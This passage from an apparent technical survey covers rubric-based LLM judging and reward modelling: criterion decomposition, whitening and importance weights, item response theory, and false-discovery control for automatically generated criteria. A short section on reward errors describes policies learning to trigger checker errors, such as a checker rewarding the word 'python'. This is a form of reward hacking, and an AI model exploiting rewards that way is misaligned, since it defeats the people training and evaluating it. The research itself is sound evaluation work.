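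Some of the correlation that Pathak and colleagues found probably comes from asking for all four scores in one call. Repeating their analysis with separate calls would show how much. Any remaining correlation would still affect a total score, so a rubric also needs a way to weight overlapping criteria.

### Splitting, filtering and weighting

Recursive Rubric Decomposition, or RRD, deals with overlap while writing the rubric. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, designed it for judging whole answers. It works as follows:

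1. A language model reads the task and eight sample answers, and proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the eight answers satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
3. One filter removes criteria that favour answers from a weaker model, Llama3-8B, over those from a stronger one, GPT-4o. Another removes criteria that largely repeat existing ones.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.
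5. The method assigns weights that allow for correlations between the remaining criteria.

Most traces for the sweets problem would satisfy the criterion "handles the fraction correctly". The model might split it into "gives the share as 16/64" and "divides top and bottom by the same number", and the digit-cancelling trace would fail only the second. In the experiments, rubrics grew from an average of 7.4 criteria to about 20.

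Splitting makes a rubric more specific, but it also creates families of related criteria. If splitting continues too long, the new criteria may describe quirks of the eight samples. The redundancy filter and the limit of 15 rejections are meant to prevent this. The filter for weaker answers relies on the stronger model's answers being better. Shen and colleagues warn that this can fail where people prefer caution or brevity, and they recommend turning the filter off in those cases.

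### Why near-copies add so little

Suppose a judge compares two answers. Let Y be +1 if the first is better and −1 if the second is. The verdict of criterion k is

$$V_k = m_k Y + Z_k$$

where m_k is the criterion's **edge**, meaning how strongly its verdicts lean towards the better answer on average, and Z_k is an error that averages zero. If **w** is the list of weights, **m** the list of edges and **Z** the list of errors, the weighted total is

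$$\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{V} = (\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{m})\,Y + \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{Z}$$

The signal, **w**ᵀ**m**, is the sum of each criterion's weight times its edge. The variance of the combined error is **w**ᵀS**w**, where S is the covariance matrix of the errors. S contains each error's variance and how much each pair of errors vary together.

When the first answer is better, the judge chooses wrongly if the combined error is below −**w**ᵀ**m**. Write Δ for the signal and V for the variance of the combined error. If the errors have no heavier tails than a normal distribution with the same variance, then for any positive λ

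$$P(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{Z} \le -\Delta) \le \exp\left(\frac{\lambda^2 V}{2} - \lambda\Delta\right)$$

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = Δ/V. Substituting this value gives

$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{m})^2}{\mathbf{w}^\top S\,\mathbf{w}}\right)$$

The same argument applies when the second answer is better. A higher ratio of squared signal to error variance therefore lowers the upper bound on the rate of mistakes. If the errors are exactly normal, accuracy depends only on this ratio and equals the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the ratio's square root.

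Suppose K criteria have the same edge m, an error variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ between every pair of errors. With equal weights, the ratio is Km²/(1 + (K − 1)ρ). Ten criteria give ten times the ratio of one if their errors are independent, but only 1.10 times if ρ is 0.9. At that correlation, adding more criteria cannot raise the ratio above 1.11 times that of one.

The copies also reduce the influence of other criteria. Suppose a rubric has ten near-copies, whose errors correlate at 0.9, and one criterion with independent errors. All eleven criteria have an edge of 0.3 and an error variance of 1.

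| Weights | Total weight of the copies, relative to the independent criterion | Ratio | Accuracy if errors are normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 | 0.118 | 63.5% |
| Whitened | 3.3 | 0.152 | 65.2% |
| Equal, after deleting nine copies | 1 | 0.180 | 66.4% |
| Best possible | 1.1 | 0.189 | 66.8% |

With equal weights, the signal is 11 × 0.3 = 3.3. The error variance is 10 + 90 × 0.9 + 1 = 92, because the ten copies form 90 ordered pairs. The ratio is 3.3²/92, or 0.118. Deleting nine copies raises it to 0.6²/2, or 0.180. The limit derived above is useful for comparing weights but far too loose to predict accuracy here. Even with the best weights, it guarantees only that the judge will be wrong less than 91% of the time.

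The best weights are proportional to S⁻¹**m**, but calculating them requires the edges, which are unknown without labelled preferences. These weights can also be unsuitable for rewards. If two criteria have edges of 0.3 and 0.2 and their errors correlate at 0.9, the best weight for the weaker one is negative. A negative weight may improve predictions, but using it in a reward would train a policy to fail a good criterion.

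### Whitening without labels

**Whitening** converts correlated scores into uncorrelated ones with equal variance. RRD then gives each of these new scores the same weight, which corresponds to weights on the original criteria of

$$\mathbf{w} \propto S^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

where **1** is a list of ones. In the example, this lowers the weight of each copy to 0.33 for every 1 given to the independent criterion. Together, the copies still have 77% of the total weight.

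Whitening is not optimal here because each copy would need an edge about three times that of the independent criterion. Shen and colleagues prove that whitening gives the best protection against the worst case if the edges of the whitened scores are never negative and there is no reason to expect one to be larger than another. In the example, the criteria have equal edges before whitening, so we should expect unequal edges afterwards. If equal edges before whitening are a reasonable guess, weights proportional to S⁻¹**1** would be better.

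A further difficulty is that S describes errors, but Shen and colleagues propose estimating it from unlabelled verdicts. Two accurate criteria will often agree because both are right, and without labels this agreement looks the same as a shared mistake. Whitening may therefore take weight away from criteria that deserve it. The estimate also needs many answers, and eight would be too few to calculate S⁻¹ᐟ² for 20 criteria without some further assumption.

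Shen and colleagues tested the method on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, where the judge must choose between a correct and a subtly incorrect answer to a question on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding. GPT-4o both wrote the criteria and judged the whole answers.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% |
| Rubric written from the question alone | 42.9% |
| Rubric written after reading sample answers | 66.8% |
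| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% |
| RRD, weights chosen by a language model | 72.4% |
| RRD, whitened weights | 73.3% |

The naive rubric made the judge worse than guessing. Most of the improvement over that rubric came from reading sample answers, while splitting and filtering added 3.2 points and whitening another 3.3. With whitening, the judge got about 12 more pairs right than with equal weights, and about three more than with weights chosen by a language model. But whitening also beat equal weights by 2.5 points on about 10,000 human preferences, where the difference is much less likely to be due to chance.

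The source of the sample answers mattered more than the weights. Half of them came from GPT-4o and half from Gemini 2.5 Pro. When all of them came from GPT-4o, the accuracy of RRD with whitened weights fell from 73.3% to 62.3%. A model given Gemini's solutions may put the correct answer into the rubric, so some of RRD's success probably comes from better sample answers.

Whitening limited the loss of accuracy when the rubric grew. Allowing 20 rejections instead of 15 lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights, but only from 73.3% to 73.1% with whitened ones. Policies trained on whitened rewards also scored higher on BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities scored with written criteria. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 81.3% with equal weights and 82.8% with whitened ones, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 68.6% and 71.1%.

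### Whether to delete near-copies

In the example with ten copies, deleting nine of them worked better than whitening. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue against such deletion in *Many Voices, One Reward*. In their method, Multi-Role Rubric Generation, a model writes criteria from the viewpoints of a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. The method removes a criterion only if its wording exactly matches an earlier one. Fu and colleagues suggest that something may be important if several roles ask for nearly the same thing.

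They compared this with a version in which a language model merged overlapping criteria and removed conflicting ones. Merging lowered accuracy for every model they tested. On JudgeBench, accuracy fell from 55.1% to 47.1% for the judge with 3 billion parameters, from 56.9% to 43.7% for the one with 7 billion, and from 65.1% to 57.1% for the one with 32 billion.

These large losses don't show that true duplicates are valuable. The merging model may have removed criteria that only looked redundant, and it removed others that it classified as conflicting. A shorter rubric also produces more ties, which seem to have counted as errors, since some of the other methods in the paper scored only slightly above 30% on JudgeBench, where guessing between two answers would give 50%.

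Five roles played by one model don't provide five independent opinions, because they share the model's knowledge and blind spots. The roles do add variety, since five rounds of ordinary rubric writing reached only 45.1% with the smallest judge. That variety is a reason to keep criteria that differ, but it doesn't help much in deciding what to do with near-copies.

Repetition may still be evidence that a quality matters. If criteria from three roles all require valid reasoning, a rubric could keep one and triple its weight. Deleting the other two without changing the weight would lose that evidence. Keeping all three requires extra verdicts, which are worthwhile only if the judge makes different mistakes on each wording, so that the mistakes partly cancel out.

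Before deleting anything, it is also necessary to decide what counts as a copy. Criteria with similar wording can give different verdicts, and criteria with different wording can give the same ones:

| Trace for the sweets problem | The simplified fraction equals 16/64 | The fraction was simplified by a valid rule | The answer is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides top and bottom by 16 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
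| Cancels the sixes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Simplifies 16/64 to 1/3 | No | No | No |

The two criteria about simplifying have similar wording, but only the one about rules catches digit-cancelling. A filter based on wording might remove the rules criterion, and so might the clustering used for the CoT Encyclopedia. The criteria "equals 16/64" and "the answer is 5" are worded differently, yet their verdicts match in all three rows. Their verdicts would differ if a trace simplified the fraction correctly and then multiplied wrongly.

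Matching verdicts therefore justify deleting a criterion only for the kinds of trace already sampled. If none of those traces cancelled digits, all three criteria could give identical verdicts, and removing the one about rules would seem harmless. Lowering the weights of similar criteria is safer than deleting them, because a rare but important difference can still affect the score. Overlap also complicates training experiments, because removing one criterion may change little unless its near-copies are removed too.

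### Weights that depend on the quality of the answer

Whitening gives a criterion the same weight for every answer to a question. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, instead treat a rubric like an exam, in which an easy question helps to identify weak students but does little to separate strong ones. **Item response theory**, developed for educational tests, describes each question by its difficulty b and its discrimination a, which is how sharply it separates better from worse candidates. In their method, the probability that an answer of quality z satisfies a criterion is

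$$P = \Phi\bigl(a(z-b)\bigr)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A small network predicts a and b from the question and the wording of the criterion, and keeps learning from new verdicts as the policy trains. The reward for a rollout is the quality z that best explains its verdicts, allowing for the fact that extreme qualities are rare.

The expected information from a criterion is

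$$I(z) = \frac{a^2\,\phi\bigl(a(z-b)\bigr)^2}{P(1-P)}$$

where φ is the height of the normal curve. For an easy criterion with a = 1 and b = −2, the information is 0.64 at a quality of −2, 0.13 at 0 and only 0.0006 at 2. This is a gradual version of saturation: as the policy improves, checking the criterion becomes less and less worthwhile.

A criterion that is rarely informative can still count heavily when a good answer fails it. At a given quality, the best weight for a criterion is proportional to

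$$\frac{a\,\phi\bigl(a(z-b)\bigr)}{P(1-P)}$$

The best weight for a criterion is the rate at which its pass probability rises with quality, divided by the variance of its verdict. This follows from the earlier ratio of signal to error, with independent errors and an edge that depends on the quality of the answer. No fixed set of weights can be best at every quality level if the criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination.

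Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −2, 0 and 2, and each has a discrimination of 1. One rollout satisfies the two easier criteria, and another satisfies the two harder ones. With equal weights, both score 2/3. If quality has a standard normal distribution, the method gives the first a reward of about 0.44 and the second about 0.24, because failing an easy criterion is strong evidence against an answer that otherwise looks good.

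The method can unfairly penalize an unusual solution. If most traces reduce 16/64 to 1/4, the method treats a criterion requiring this step as easy and marks down a sound trace that skips it. It assumes that a trace becomes more likely to pass every criterion as a single underlying quality rises, which isn't true when a criterion requires one particular route and other routes are also valid.

Yazdani and colleagues tested the rewards on whole answers to medical, scientific and general requests. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy trained on them satisfied 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than one trained on an ordinary weighted average. With a smaller Qwen model and a Llama model, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each condition had only one training run, so the evidence that the rewards improve answers is weak.

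The time savings are more convincing. Judging only half of the criteria, chosen with the information formula, roughly halved the time spent on judging. The 4-billion-parameter policy's average score stayed within 0.1 points of the score from ordinary training with every criterion.

However, item response theory does not remove redundancy. It assumes that verdicts are independent once the quality of an answer is known, so ten near-copies of a criterion would count as ten separate pieces of evidence. Yazdani and colleagues found that the estimated quality accounted for 73–85% of the dependence between pairs of criteria. Much of the remaining dependence was between criteria with similar wording. The judge assessed each criterion separately, so the dependence did not come from asking for several verdicts at once. But the estimated quality may include the judge's overall impression, which would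 affect every verdict in the same way as real quality.

### Weights based on importance

None of these statistical methods accounts for how much a criterion ought to matter. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask a language model which criterion in each pair is more important for a particular request. They show the model each pair in both orders and count the answer only if it is the same both times. The criterion judged more important should have α times the weight of the other, where α is a fixed number above 1. If neither is judged more important, their weights should be equal.

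The method puts these ratios into a matrix and takes its principal eigenvector, which gives the weights that best reconcile them. If validity ranks above having the right share of red sweets, both rank above tidy layout, and α is 2, the weights are 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. If the comparisons are too inconsistent, the model repeats them after being shown its earlier reasons, and the method keeps the new set only if it is more consistent.

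Yang and colleagues compared weighting methods using the same criteria and the same verdicts on whole answers, which isolates the effect of the weights better than comparing complete systems. On JudgeBench, equal weights gave 76.2% accuracy, whitened weights 77.2% and importance weights 78.3%. Across six benchmarks, whitening gained an average of 1.7 points over equal weights and importance weighting gained 2.6. Yang and colleagues chose α and the threshold for repeating comparisons separately for each benchmark, which may account for some of importance weighting's small lead over whitening.

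Importance weights also gave better results in training. On BiGGen Bench, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy scored 71.8 after training with equal weights, 72.5 with whitened weights and 73.8 with importance weights.

Yang and colleagues argue against equal weights partly because criteria can overlap. In their example, an answer about longer opening hours wins because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria, although the other answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks. Comparing the criteria's importance does not reliably solve this. Two copies of an important criterion will tie with each other and beat the same minor criteria, so both receive a high weight. If the model considered all 11 criteria in the earlier example equally important, the weights would be equal and the ratio would be the lowest in the table.

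Importance could guide how much a quality should count, and correlation could then guide how to divide that weight among overlapping criteria. But an important criterion also needs a judge that can apply it. In a mathematical proof, the validity of every step may matter more than anything else in the rubric. If the judge often misses invalid steps, giving validity more weight will also reward traces whose errors it overlooks.

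## Testing whether a criterion measures anything

Some criteria in a rubric may have nothing to do with the quality of the reasoning, however carefully the rubric weights them. RLCER generates new criteria throughout training and keeps a criterion for a problem if the correlation between its verdicts and correct answers is above 0.2. With only a handful of rollouts, many irrelevant criteria pass this test by chance.

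### How often an irrelevant criterion passes

Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct, and five of the eight satisfy a criterion that has no connection with the answer. Every set of five rollouts is then equally likely to be the set that satisfies it, and there are 56 such sets. The number of sets with exactly a correct rollouts is

$$\binom{4}{a}\binom{4}{5-a}$$

This gives 4 sets for a = 1, 24 for a = 2, 24 for a = 3 and 4 for a = 4. The correlation is 1/√15, or 0.26, with three correct rollouts and two wrong ones, and 0.77 with four correct and one wrong. Both are high enough to pass, so the irrelevant criterion passes on 28 of the 56 sets, or half of them.

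Doubling the number of rollouts to 16 helps only moderately. If 8 of the 16 are correct and 8 satisfy the criterion, there are 12,870 possible sets of rollouts that satisfy it. The correlation exceeds 0.2 when at least five of the eight rollouts in the set are correct, which happens in 3,136 + 784 + 64 + 1 = 3,985 sets, or 31%. About six of twenty such criteria would therefore exceed the threshold by chance.

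Sheng and colleagues trained RLCER with eight rollouts per problem, so the 50% figure applies. With a separate rubric for each trace, there are 40 to 120 criteria to test per problem.

The chance of passing also depends on how hard the problem is. The table shows it for an irrelevant criterion and eight rollouts.

| Rollouts that satisfy the criterion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
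| 4 of 8 correct | 50% | 21% | 50% | 24% | 50% | 21% | 50% |
| 1 of 8 correct | 13% | 25% | 38% | 50% | 63% | 75% | 0% |

The top row zigzags because when an even number of rollouts satisfy the criterion, they can split equally between correct and wrong, and a tie fails. In the bottom row, where only one rollout is correct, a criterion that up to six rollouts satisfy passes whenever the correct one is among them. A bland criterion such as "restates the question", which six of eight rollouts might satisfy, would therefore pass three times out of four on a hard problem.

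### Whether the errors average out

One defence of such a lenient test is that training covers thousands of problems. A criterion that passes by chance rewards an arbitrary feature of the traces, and that feature changes from problem to problem. Good criteria push the model in the same direction each time, so their effects should add up while those of the chance criteria cancel out.

There is some evidence for this from a related setting. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, mostly rewards for final answers. If a checker wrongly accepts a share ρ⁺ of the wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share ρ⁻ of the right ones, and its errors are otherwise random, the average training signal shrinks by the factor

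$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A checker that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones still leaves 70% of the signal. In one cited study, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.0% on MATH-500 even with the rewards for 40% of its training questions reversed, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. A Llama model, however, collapsed when only 30% were reversed. In another study, reversing the rewards of 10% of individual rollouts, instead of whole groups, lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

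Errors that the policy can learn to trigger don't cancel out. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, training with a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" left accuracy at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. A model that writes criteria could cause a milder version of this failure if it wrongly favors the same feature, such as visible checking, on every problem.

Another problem with RLCER is that it chooses criteria on the same rollouts that it then rewards. As with coin-toss verdicts, this selection makes irrelevant criteria favour correct rollouts on every problem. Their correlation with correctness would disappear on new rollouts.

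Averaging over many problems removes the arbitrary content of these criteria but not their built-in link to the answer, which leaves an extra outcome reward. This reward may be harmless and might even improve accuracy, but a rise in accuracy is then weak evidence that the criteria describe good reasoning.

The same bias affects the reward for writing criteria. If verdicts were coin tosses and half the answers were right, 36% of the criteria would still count as valid, and the writer would earn credit for all of them.

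### Testing on fresh traces

The basic remedy is to propose criteria on some data and test them on other data. For criteria that apply across problems, the procedure could be:

1. Split the problems into two sets, keeping all the traces for a problem together.
2. Have a model propose criteria from the traces in the first set, then fix their wording.
3. Have a judge apply the criteria to the second set without knowing which answers are right.
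4. Compare the verdicts on right and wrong traces, and allow for the number of criteria tested.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly this procedure to describe how two language models differ, rather than how right and wrong reasoning differ. One model reads about 20 pairs of responses and proposes a difference. Another model then scores responses to new prompts without being told which of the two models being compared wrote them.

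To check a method for finding differences between models, researchers secretly instructed one of two otherwise identical models to adopt a persona, then looked for the persona using prompts about other subjects. On average, 34.6 of the 35 proposed differences passed the test, but only about 65% identified the persona. The others usually described a related but less specific trait. A criterion can likewise predict right answers on fresh data without naming the property that matters.

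Criteria written for a single problem must be tested on fresh rollouts of that problem. RLCER could sample 16 rollouts, choose criteria on one half and use them to reward the other, then swap the halves so that no rollout is wasted. A criterion chosen by luck would then have no built-in link to the answers it rewards. This would double the number of rollouts per problem. Splitting the current eight into halves of four would avoid that, but would make the choice of criteria even noisier.

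The separation also has to hold in practice. In *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, Sargsyan (2025) describes a system for automated research that keeps test data in files that the model's code cannot open. Even this can't hide a public dataset that comes with a software library. Likewise, a model that writes criteria may have seen solutions to well-known competition problems during training.

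### Permutation tests

A **permutation test** measures how surprising a result would be if the criterion were irrelevant. It keeps the verdicts fixed, repeatedly shuffles the labels "right" and "wrong" among the traces, and recalculates the difference each time. The **p-value** is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one.

Eight rollouts are few enough to count every possible shuffle. Suppose three of the four correct rollouts satisfy a criterion and none of the four wrong ones do. The correlation is 0.77, far above RLCER's threshold, but 4 of the 56 possible shuffles would give a correlation this high, so the p-value is 0.07. Even a criterion that perfectly separates the four correct rollouts from the four wrong ones has a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014.

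Combining problems makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose a general criterion is tested on 50 new problems, each with four correct and four wrong rollouts, and five of the eight rollouts for each problem satisfy it. If the criterion were irrelevant, about 125 correct rollouts would satisfy it, give or take 5. If 140 do, the p-value is about 0.003, even though the gap is only 15 percentage points (70% of correct rollouts against 55% of wrong ones). The shuffling should be done within each problem. Otherwise, a criterion that rollouts satisfy mainly on easy problems would seem to predict correct answers.

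This example uses 400 rollouts. Detecting the same difference for a criterion that applies to only one problem would take roughly as many rollouts of that problem, which is rarely practical. General criteria are therefore much easier to test than problem-specific ones.

A p-value calculated from a judge's verdicts also doesn't account for possible errors in those verdicts. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used a paired permutation test to compare two research assistants on 65 questions. The p-value for the difference was 0.003 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge and 0.219 with Gemini 3 Flash.

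### Testing many criteria at once

Suppose 10 of 100 criteria are related to the quality of the reasoning, and each test accepts a criterion if its p-value is below 0.05. If the tests detect eight of the ten, they will also accept about 4.5 of the 90 irrelevant ones, so 36% of the accepted criteria will be worthless. The **false discovery rate** is the average of this share. If R is the number of accepted criteria and V the number of those that are irrelevant, then

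$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,\,1)}\right]$$

The **Benjamini–Hochberg procedure** keeps the rate below a chosen level, here 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with 0.05 × k/m, where m is the number of tests. It then finds the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit, and accepts every criterion up to that rank. Here is an example with ten criteria:

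| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.048 | 0.035 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.200 | 0.040 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.450 | 0.045 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.050 | No | No |

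The criterion at rank 3 exceeds its own limit, but the procedure accepts it because the criterion at rank 5 is within its limit. Testing each criterion separately at 0.05 would have accepted seven. Testing each at 0.005, to make even one false discovery unlikely, would have accepted only one.

RLCER's groups are too small for this procedure. The smallest possible p-value is 0.014, so with 40 criteria, none would pass unless at least 12 separated the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly.

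The guarantee holds if the tests are independent, and also for some kinds of positive correlation. Near-copies of a criterion can still be a problem because they tend to pass or fail together. If a rubric contains ten versions of one irrelevant criterion, the procedure will usually reject them all but occasionally accept all ten, so a particular rubric can be mostly worthless even when the average share of false discoveries is low.

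Benjamini–Hochberg also needs all the p-values before it can decide anything, so it does not suit a training run that keeps producing new criteria. **Online** methods decide on each criterion as it arrives. Sargsyan uses one called LORD, which treats the permitted error rate as a budget. Every test spends part of the budget, and every discovery adds to it. If α is the target rate and W₀ the starting budget, the limit for test t is

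$$\alpha_t = \gamma_t W_0 + (\alpha - W_0)\sum_{j:\,\tau_j<t}\gamma_{t-\tau_j}$$

where τ_j is the time of the j-th discovery. The γ values add up to 1 and shrink over time, so a recent discovery raises the limit more than an old one. Sargsyan illustrates the method with five proposed improvements to a classifier, for a target of 5% and a starting budget of 0.5%:

| Test | p-value | Limit | Discovery? |
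|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | No |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | No |
| 5 | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | No |

The limit rises about ninefold after the first discovery, then falls after the failed second test. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, the false discovery rate was about 1% with LORD and 41% with a fixed limit of 0.05 for each hypothesis. But LORD's early limits are very strict, so it will miss many real effects, especially weak ones.

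No such method guarantees that an accepted criterion will stay useful. A p-value applies to the policy that wrote the test traces, and that policy keeps changing. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a checker without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

### False discoveries in automated searches

A model that reads examples and reports a pattern can easily find one that isn't there. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its experiments covered the behaviour of language and image models, not criteria for reasoning. In one task, a model looked for dishes for which another model writes longer recipes in French than in English. In another, it looked for prompts that lead to pictures of cats of a particular colour.

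The team tried several common methods, such as asking the target model about its own behaviour or having an agent probe it and keep a research log. These methods relied on the searching model's judgement rather than a statistical test. The team then checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries. They estimated that the false discovery rate, the share of reported patterns that were false, ranged from 0.4 to 0.95 depending on the method, though elsewhere they give the upper end as 1.

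Their first remedy spends half the queries on the search and the other half on testing what it found. The evidence takes the form of an **e-value**, a number whose average is at most 1 if the pattern isn't real. A p-value p converts to an e-value by the formula

$$E = \kappa\,p^{\kappa-1}$$

for a κ between 0 and 1 that the researcher fixes in advance. If κ is 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5. If three batches of new queries each give 0.01, the combined evidence is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. p-values can't simply be multiplied in this way.

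A version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values, called eBH, then decides which patterns to accept. With a 10% target for the false discovery rate and a maximum of ten hypotheses, a single pattern needs an e-value of at least 100 to be accepted, but two can be accepted together if both reach 50. The guarantee on the false discovery rate holds however the hypotheses depend on one another, which would be useful for overlapping criteria. In the experiments, eBH brought the false discovery rate down to about 10%, but the searches found 36% fewer real patterns on average for the same number of queries.

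Part of this loss arises because eBH requires the maximum number of hypotheses to be set in advance. If a researcher allows for 50 and tests only 20, the required evidence is 2.5 times as high as it needs to be. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested. To prevent this flexibility from biasing the result, the model that chooses what to test next is given only a rough category for the strength of the evidence so far, not the target's responses. DISCO also stops testing a hypothesis after three rounds, or sooner if the evidence is very strong. It made more real discoveries than the other methods with the same guarantee.

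The false discovery rate for reasoning criteria could be higher or lower than in these experiments. Researchers could easily run a similar audit by testing each criterion that a method accepts on new rollouts.

### Repeatable verdicts and agreement between judges

Statistical tests treat the verdicts as data, but the verdicts themselves may be unreliable. There are four separate things to find out about a criterion:

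- whether the same judge gives the same verdict each time
- whether different judges agree
- whether the verdicts predict quality on new problems
- whether satisfying the criterion makes answers better

The criterion "contains more than 300 words" would do very well on the first two, since a program could apply it, but that doesn't show whether longer traces are better.

Filters that need no human labels mostly address the first two. Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Prosa*, had GPT-5.2 write 12,920 yes-or-no criteria for 1,000 conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. Three judges then applied the criteria to whole answers from 16 models, not to reasoning steps. Five filters followed:

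1. Remove criteria that all 16 models satisfy.
2. Remove criteria that all 16 fail.
3. Remove criteria that the two top-ranked models fail and the bottom-ranked model satisfies.
4. Remove criteria whose verdict changes over three identical runs.
5. Drop any question that has no criteria left.

The first three filters required at least two of the three judges to agree. In total, filtering removed 4,512 criteria (34.9%) and 19 questions. All three judges then ranked the 16 models in the same order, whereas at least two of the ranks had differed before filtering. When the judges gave each answer a single overall rating instead of using criteria, the two who differed most agreed on only 7 of the 16 ranks.

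The average gap between neighbouring models also grew by 47%, from 2.22 to 3.26 points. Most of this growth comes from the scoring arithmetic, because removing criteria on which all models get the same verdict leaves the differences between models unchanged but divides them by a smaller total. If all the removed criteria had been like this, the gap would have grown by 54%. The actual figures imply that the removed third of the criteria accounted for only about 4% of the difference between the best and worst models, so the filters discarded criteria that contributed little.

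The filters are much weaker at finding irrelevant criteria. Suppose an irrelevant feature appears in half of the models' answers, and judges recognise it reliably. The first, second and fourth filters will almost never remove a criterion based on that feature, and the third will remove it only about one time in eight. The third filter's ranking comes from the same criteria, so if most of them were misguided, the filter would remove the good ones. Item response theory has a similar weakness because it estimates quality from the verdicts.

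Agreement between judges is also not evidence that they agree with people. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clearer wording improves both kinds of agreement. Five judges from three companies scored whole texts, and Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the clauses on which they disagreed most. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way.

On news summaries, agreement between the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the control, it was 0.572. Agreement with human experts did not detectably change (the difference was −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and casual dialogue, the rewriting had no clear effect on either measure. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses before collecting the scores.

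An unclear clause can be read in several ways, and the judges' scores don't show which reading people had in mind. For example, "simplifies the fraction correctly" might refer to the result or to the method. Rewriting it as "the simplified fraction equals the original" would make judges agree, but a trace that got an equal fraction by cancelling matching digits would pass every time, even though that method is invalid.

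Judges can agree on an obvious mistake. One medical criterion is satisfied only if the response does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, two judges marked it as satisfied for a response that did nothing but ask for more information, although one of them had correctly explained that the response failed.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with three human raters on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The figures are correlations between pairs of raters.

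| What they rated | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Meeting the task's checkable requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two qualities, judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the human level, compared with 88% for checkable requirements. Averaging more judges did not close the gap, because it moved the scores towards what the judges had in common. This suggests that, in mathematical reasoning, judges are more reliable at assessing whether a calculation is valid than whether a step is insightful.

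There is less evidence about individual steps. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), three older judges scored each step as correct, partly flawed or wrong. Their agreement on 500 steps was 0.657, again on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is fairly good, but it doesn't show how often the judges were right.

### Prediction and cause

A criterion that predicts right answers on new problems may still be useless as advice. For instance, traces with fewer abandoned attempts are more often right, but a model that never abandons an attempt will stay stuck on bad ones. Testing whether satisfying a criterion causes right answers requires changing whether a trace satisfies it and seeing what happens to the answer.

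One way to test a criterion is to put it in the prompt for a random half of the attempts and compare accuracy between the halves. The other half should get an equally long but irrelevant instruction, because any list of requirements may make a model more careful. In Gu and colleagues' self-distillation experiment, a rubric for a different question worked almost as well as the right one. Researchers should also check that including the criterion makes traces satisfy it more often. If it doesn't, unchanged accuracy is little evidence against the criterion.

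Sheng and colleagues ran a rough version of this test by using criteria as hints, but they compared hints with no hints. They also tested whole rubrics, so the results don't show which criteria helped. Editing traces, as Feng and colleagues did when they deleted failed branches, gives more control over what changes, but it may also remove useful text or make the trace read unnaturally.

### Faults that leave the answer correct

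Most of these tests define quality as reaching the right answer, so they can't provide evidence for a criterion about a fault that leaves the answer unchanged. If 80% of traces reach the right answer both with and without a certain fault, the correlation between the fault and correctness is zero, and more rollouts only make the estimate more precise.

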